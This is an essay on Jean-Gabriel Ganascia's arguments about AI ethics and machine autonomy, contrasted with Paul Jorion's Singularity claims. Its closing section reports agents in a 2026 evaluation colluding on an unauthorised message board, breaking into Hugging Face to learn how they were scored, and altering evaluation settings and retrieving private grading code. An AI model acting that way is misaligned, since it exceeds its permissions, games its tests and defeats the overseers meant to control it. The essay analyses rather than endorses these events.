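Ganascia's *Servitudes virtuelles* (2025) is also about ethics itself. A bookseller's record of the June 2025 paperback gives the subtitle as ethics and politics in the digital age, and the description there opens with the question of why a computerised society needs a new ethics. According to Seuil, Ganascia taps the usual ethical principles with a hammer to hear whether they ring full or hollow, an image that goes back to Nietzsche.

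Ganascia had been discussing related questions for some time. The outline of his conference slides, *Apprentissage machine, masses de données et éthique du numérique* (Ganascia, 2020), includes a part on "ethics of principles". The slides cite the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines are based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. After a part on induction and causality, they end by setting ethics beside epistemology, the study of what can be known. A year later, in *Éthique du numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle* (Ganascia, 2021), he began by trying to clarify the terms and remarked that neither ten minutes nor a lifetime would be enough to define them.

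A committee that recommends "fairness" has not told a court which inequality to accept, because a risk score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose that police re-arrest 60 of every 100 people released in one district and 20 of every 100 in another. A score flags 60 people as risky in the first district and 20 in the second, and in both places police later re-arrest three-quarters of those flagged. By that measure the score treats the districts alike. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 40 people who are not re-arrested in the first district, and only 5 of the 80 in the second. When re-arrest rates differ, no imperfect score can have the same precision, rate of missed cases and rate of false alarms in both districts.

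Seuil complains more broadly that the opinions of such committees mostly end in vain recommendations, and sometimes echo outdated fears while avoiding obvious risks. The publisher wrote this to sell the book, and it may be blunter than anything in the book itself. On the same page, Seuil also describes Ganascia as a former chair of the CNRS committee.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-technology group from Grenoble known for its campaign against nanotechnology, thinks the committees are worse than ineffective. Its satire *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, which appeared after the book, describes Ganascia's work as *critique d'accompagnement*, criticism that accompanies a technology instead of opposing it. On this view, an ethicist who sits on committees labels an imposed project "responsible". The public hears that someone has raised the objections, and the project continues. The satire gives the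 book's cover, which shows a hammer breaking a smartphone, as an example. It argues that the cover borrows the imagery of people who actually reject the technology, and so helps to defuse their protest.

Some of his record fits the charge. He defended StopCovid while chairing an ethics committee, and his criticism is often measured. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *A terme, l'intelligence artificielle se substituera-t-elle au médecin ?*, Ganascia discussed Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur known in France for dramatic forecasts about AI. He called Alexandre's claim about selecting embryos to raise the average IQ excessive, but credited him with "excellent intuitions" about the power of digital companies and judged the problem serious, if perhaps less dramatic than Alexandre made out.

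But measured criticism can still end in a refusal, as his did over brain implants. The satire also faults him either way, treating him as an accomplice for mild criticism and as a thief of other people's radicalism for the smashed phone on the cover. Its narrator admits having only skimmed a summary of *Servitudes virtuelles* on a bookseller's screen, and ends by promising a later demonstration.

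Ganascia told Froidevaux that such committees can only advise and persuade. CNRS describes COMETS as an independent body attached to its governing board, so the committee's advice goes to people who can act on it or ignore it. Its chair may also reach legislators directly. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* (2018) records a hearing before deputies who were preparing a revision of the bioethics law.

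Advice of this kind has sometimes preceded a ban. France's national bioethics council, which is also purely advisory, condemned reproductive cloning in 1997, and parliament made it a crime in 2004. But cloning had few defenders, and no large industry depended on it. Companies that rely on collecting personal data have far more to lose from a limit and more money to fight it.

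## France Culture, February 2025, and his writing on generative AI

France Culture's programme on weak and strong AI came at the end of a fortnight of major AI news. On 21 January 2025, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend 500 billion dollars on data centres for OpenAI. Six days later, the success of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cut almost 600 billion dollars from the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia. Politicians and executives were about to meet at the Grand Palais in Paris for an AI summit on 10 and 11 February. *IA : il faut qu'on s'parle !* (2025), a press release from France Culture's sister station France Inter, announced a special day of programmes on AI.

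On 4 February, SCAI publicised the France Culture programme as "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia". The last word is probably a pun, because the French *paranoïa* ends in "ia" and IA is the French abbreviation for AI. The announcement does not include the series title or the broadcast date. Ganascia's fellow guests were Giada Pistilli, a philosopher who worked as an ethicist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Axel Cypel, an engineer who writes and lectures on AI.

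The producers wanted to know whether experts agree on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, whether strong AI is scientifically plausible, and whether people are right to worry about it. The announcement quotes none of the guests and no transcript was found, so it is unclear which of them thought AGI plausible or how they defined it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The announcement sets a harder test, in which a strong AI should do everything a person does, including opening a door or picking up a glass of water, and so needs a body. A system without a body could pass OpenAI's test if enough of the valuable work is done on a screen.

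People were still misunderstanding each other in this way in November 2026, after a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. Wang's former colleague Yann LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so LeCun presumably meant that no single system can do both. He and Wang could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligence. Michael Jordan complained to Cerf that the words keep changing, because "AI wasn't enough" and people moved on to AGI and then to superintelligence.

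The programme also included a report from the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris. Laure Soulier, a lecturer at Sorbonne University, and her doctoral student Salim Aissi explained how they had combined a large language model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they work, and gradually favours the actions that bring rewards. It usually starts with no knowledge of the world, and may need an enormous number of attempts to learn what a door handle does. A language model has processed thousands of descriptions of doors and can suggest a sensible first step, but those descriptions don't show whether a particular handle turns.

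Aissi, Soulier and their colleagues had already found a problem with combining language models and reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models in a simulated world made of text, and the models did worse when the researchers reworded the prompts. The team proposed a change to the training that reduced the problem, but this is still short of a machine that can do everything.

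### Since ChatGPT

Ganascia spoke at a workshop for newcomers to machine learning on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The outline of his slides, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence & Large Scale Machine Learning* (Ganascia, 2022), has a part headed "Regulation is not the Solution!", followed by one on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time. The heading could mean that laws are the wrong tool or only that they are not enough.

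In spring 2023 CESE published a notice that its committee on education, culture and communication had heard Ganascia on AI in a "carte blanche" session. Guests at such sessions are normally free to choose what to talk about, and the notice doesn't record what he chose. In 2024 Seuil published a book by him for general readers, which a 2026 keynote biography lists in English as *AI Explained to Humans*. The Conversation France appears to have published nothing under his name. No comment by him on the events of 2026 has been found either, though he may well have made some on the radio.

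He has also used language models in his own research. CSAuthors, a database of computer science papers, lists *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* among his 2025 publications. He and his co-authors used language models to turn news articles into lists of numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects. They then followed the articles that fitted no group and found that these often grew into recognisable topics later. Ganascia made his name with programs whose reasoning a person can read, so he has now used the rival approach as well. Using a language model to sort news doesn't commit him to any view on whether it understands the news.

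None of these titles and notices states what he thinks a language model does or lacks. The best evidence of how he might judge one is an article he signed four years before ChatGPT. Its definition of an artificial agent is broad enough to cover the systems of 2026.

### The car that would not go to the pool

In *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, an article about "killer robots" for a French defence journal, Ganascia (2018) began with the Greek roots of *autonomy*, which mean "self" and "law". The word first described a city that makes its own laws. Enlightenment philosophers then applied it to a person who throws off religion and tradition and decides for himself which maxims to follow. The opposite is heteronomy, where the law comes from outside. Ganascia counted hunger, pain and anger among the outside forces, so by this standard even people are never fully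 autonomous.

Ganascia then imagined a car that was autonomous in this strict sense. When its owner asks to go to the swimming pool, the car refuses, on the pretext that parking there is awkward or that it has better things to do. Nobody would want such a car. Real driverless cars have only the technical kind of autonomy, since they work out the route to a destination they are given. He thought "automaton" would be a better name for them.

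He also denied that such a machine is an agent in the philosopher's sense, because an agent is the origin of its actions. Artificial agents, he wrote, only carry out instructions people have written for them, and amount to "perfectly identified" sequences of material causes. He compared the phrase "autonomous agent" to Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's joke about a knife without a blade whose handle is missing. But he accepted that the phrase describes real technology. For an engineer, an agent is anything with sensors, possible actions, a procedure for choosing between them, and goals or a reward function.

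A language model that only answers questions barely meets this definition, but one that can run commands on a computer meets it easily. The results of its commands serve as its sensors, and the neural network determines its next action. The user's request supplies the goal, and its developers have usually trained it with a reward function. In Ganascia's terms it is an automaton, however well it writes, because it did not choose the goal.

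Ganascia's claim about written instructions fits generative AI less well. In Nota's *Interview avec François Fleuret* (2023), Fleuret, a machine learning researcher, explains that people write a program with adjustable parameters, knowing that some values would make it work but not which ones. They start from random values and change them little by little until the program works. GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion of these values, and no one wrote any of them by hand. People did write the procedure that adjusted the values and the measure of success. But they cannot read the result as they would an ordinary program, so the causes inside it are far from perfectly identified.

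Ganascia could drop that phrase and keep his conclusion, since a machine that runs on material causes is not the origin of what it does, whether or not anyone understands those causes. But many philosophers think human beings run on material causes too. If that disqualifies a machine as an agent, it also disqualifies people, unless they have something more. Ganascia doesn't say in the article what that would be.

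His treatment of weapons has a more practical flaw. Open letters from AI researchers had warned of weapons that select their own targets, and he replied that the answer depends on what "select" means. He argued that a weapon that picks out whatever matches a preset criterion, such as the radar signature of a tank, is nothing new, since a land mine already selects its victims without human intervention. As for a weapon that decides for itself whom to attack, he said that no one knows how to build one and no responsible soldier would use it. He concluded that the fear of a revolution in warfare had little basis.

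The 2015 letter did not depend on the second meaning. It gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet "pre-defined criteria", and warned that such weapons would be cheap enough to spread everywhere. A drone that recognises faces can search for one particular person, which a mine cannot do, so a weapon can change warfare without choosing its own ends. Ganascia had mentioned face recognition himself, but he treated it as more of the same because the machine had still not chosen its own ends.

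### Paul Jorion's Singularity

Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist and economist who has also worked in AI, took the opposite view to Ganascia's. In *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent* (Ribot, 2024), a March 2024 interview for the French regional press, he said the Singularity had already happened, on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. He defined the Singularity as the point at which people lose control of technological development because something exists that is more intelligent than they are and can make decisions.

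Jorion drew part of his evidence from the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from games between human players and beat one of the world's best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero (which Jorion mistakenly called AlphaZero), received only the rules, played against itself and then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. He concluded that progress is faster without human involvement, and that two AIs cleverer than people might improve very quickly by talking to each other.

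He also cited some odd conversations. In one test, engineers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a mass of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 to find it. The model found it and added that someone had perhaps put it there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

The Go result shows that a program can do better without human examples. But DeepMind's engineers still set the rules, defined winning and decided when to stop the training, which is what Ganascia means by technical autonomy. The pizza remark suggests that a model can detect that it is being tested, which matters for anyone who relies on tests, but it doesn't show that people had lost control of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with a newer model, which suggests that GPT-4 had not ended human control.

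Jorion might answer that he meant technology as a whole, which no single company can stop because its rivals would carry on. This is a better argument, but it is about competition between companies and would hold even if the machines were much less clever. It is also hard to reconcile with his advice to Ribot that the essential thing was to use this revolution to "define what we want to do", which people can hardly do if they have already lost control.

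In *The Prince and the Honest Man Facing the Singularity*, Jorion (2024) found it curious that so many people expect a superior intelligence to make getting rid of humanity its first concern. He suspected that this belief came from a deep-seated fear of anything new, much as Ganascia traced it to the golem. Jorion had been very pessimistic about the world's problems, but when GPT-4 appeared he said to himself that "the cavalry has arrived".

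Jorion and Ganascia disagreed about whether machines had overtaken people. Both thought machines would not set out to destroy people, Jorion because he saw no good reason why a superior intelligence would want to, and Ganascia because he thought a machine could not want anything. Neither argument addresses a machine that does damage in the course of doing something else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

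In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, where Pistilli worked when she joined Ganascia on the radio. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

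If METR read the motive correctly, Ganascia was right on one point, because these agents were taking a test and apparently trying to find out what would count as doing well in it. They did not behave like the car that has better things to do, and nothing in METR's finding requires a will of their own or a freely chosen goal.

They still did things their operators did not intend. In Ganascia's definition, only the goal is fixed and the machine chooses its actions, which is harmless when it can only steer and brake. An agent that can write code and use a network has far more ways to pursue its goal, including many that its operators never thought to forbid. In his example, the car would now accept the trip to the pool but break into an office on the way to find out how its journeys are scored.

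He had also assumed that a truly autonomous machine would be useless, because its owners could not predict it or make it serve their purposes. Yet according to the first sentence of the same article, engineers call a machine autonomous when its behaviour is both unpredictable and effective. That is a fair description of the OpenAI agents. Companies build such systems because they are effective, and tolerate some unpredictability.

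An episode on 19 July is harder to place in either of Ganascia's two kinds of autonomy. According to OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that alters the settings of its own test is no longer simply carrying out an objective that someone gave it, but it hasn't set itself a new end in Kant's sense either.

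Ganascia could reply that people lost control only for a time. METR investigated, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and nothing about it was irreversible, whereas the Singularity would have to be. This is a good answer to Jorion, but a weaker defence of Ganascia's assurance to La Réserve Magazine that people would *always* keep control, since the agents had organised an attack on another company before anyone stopped them.

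A reply closer to his own interests would be about responsibility. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state blames a company, and Ganascia has usually seen the danger in companies. Another of his 2025 papers deals with overdetermination, in which several causes would each have been enough to produce an effect. The 700 attackers raise a similar puzzle. The break-in would probably still have happened if any one agent had been removed, so asking whether each agent was necessary clears them all. If agents are not the origin of their actions, as he argued in 2018, the search for someone to blame moves to the people who built and tested them. But a court can hold a company responsible for a machine because the company failed to control it.

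Ganascia's 2018 article also contains the beginnings of a remedy. It ends with a fighter pilot who blacks out under acceleration while the autopilot holds the course and altitude until he wakes. The autopilot makes him more autonomous because it does what he would have wanted. Ganascia thought machines could help in the same way when an operator has too much to attend to. No one can read everything that 1,200 agents write to each other, so other programs would have to do much of the watching. Nothing in an autopilot's task, however, would lead it to interfere with the controls that let the pilot take over again. A program that watches agents like these would have to withstand attempts to change its settings, and OpenAI's evaluation did not withstand them.
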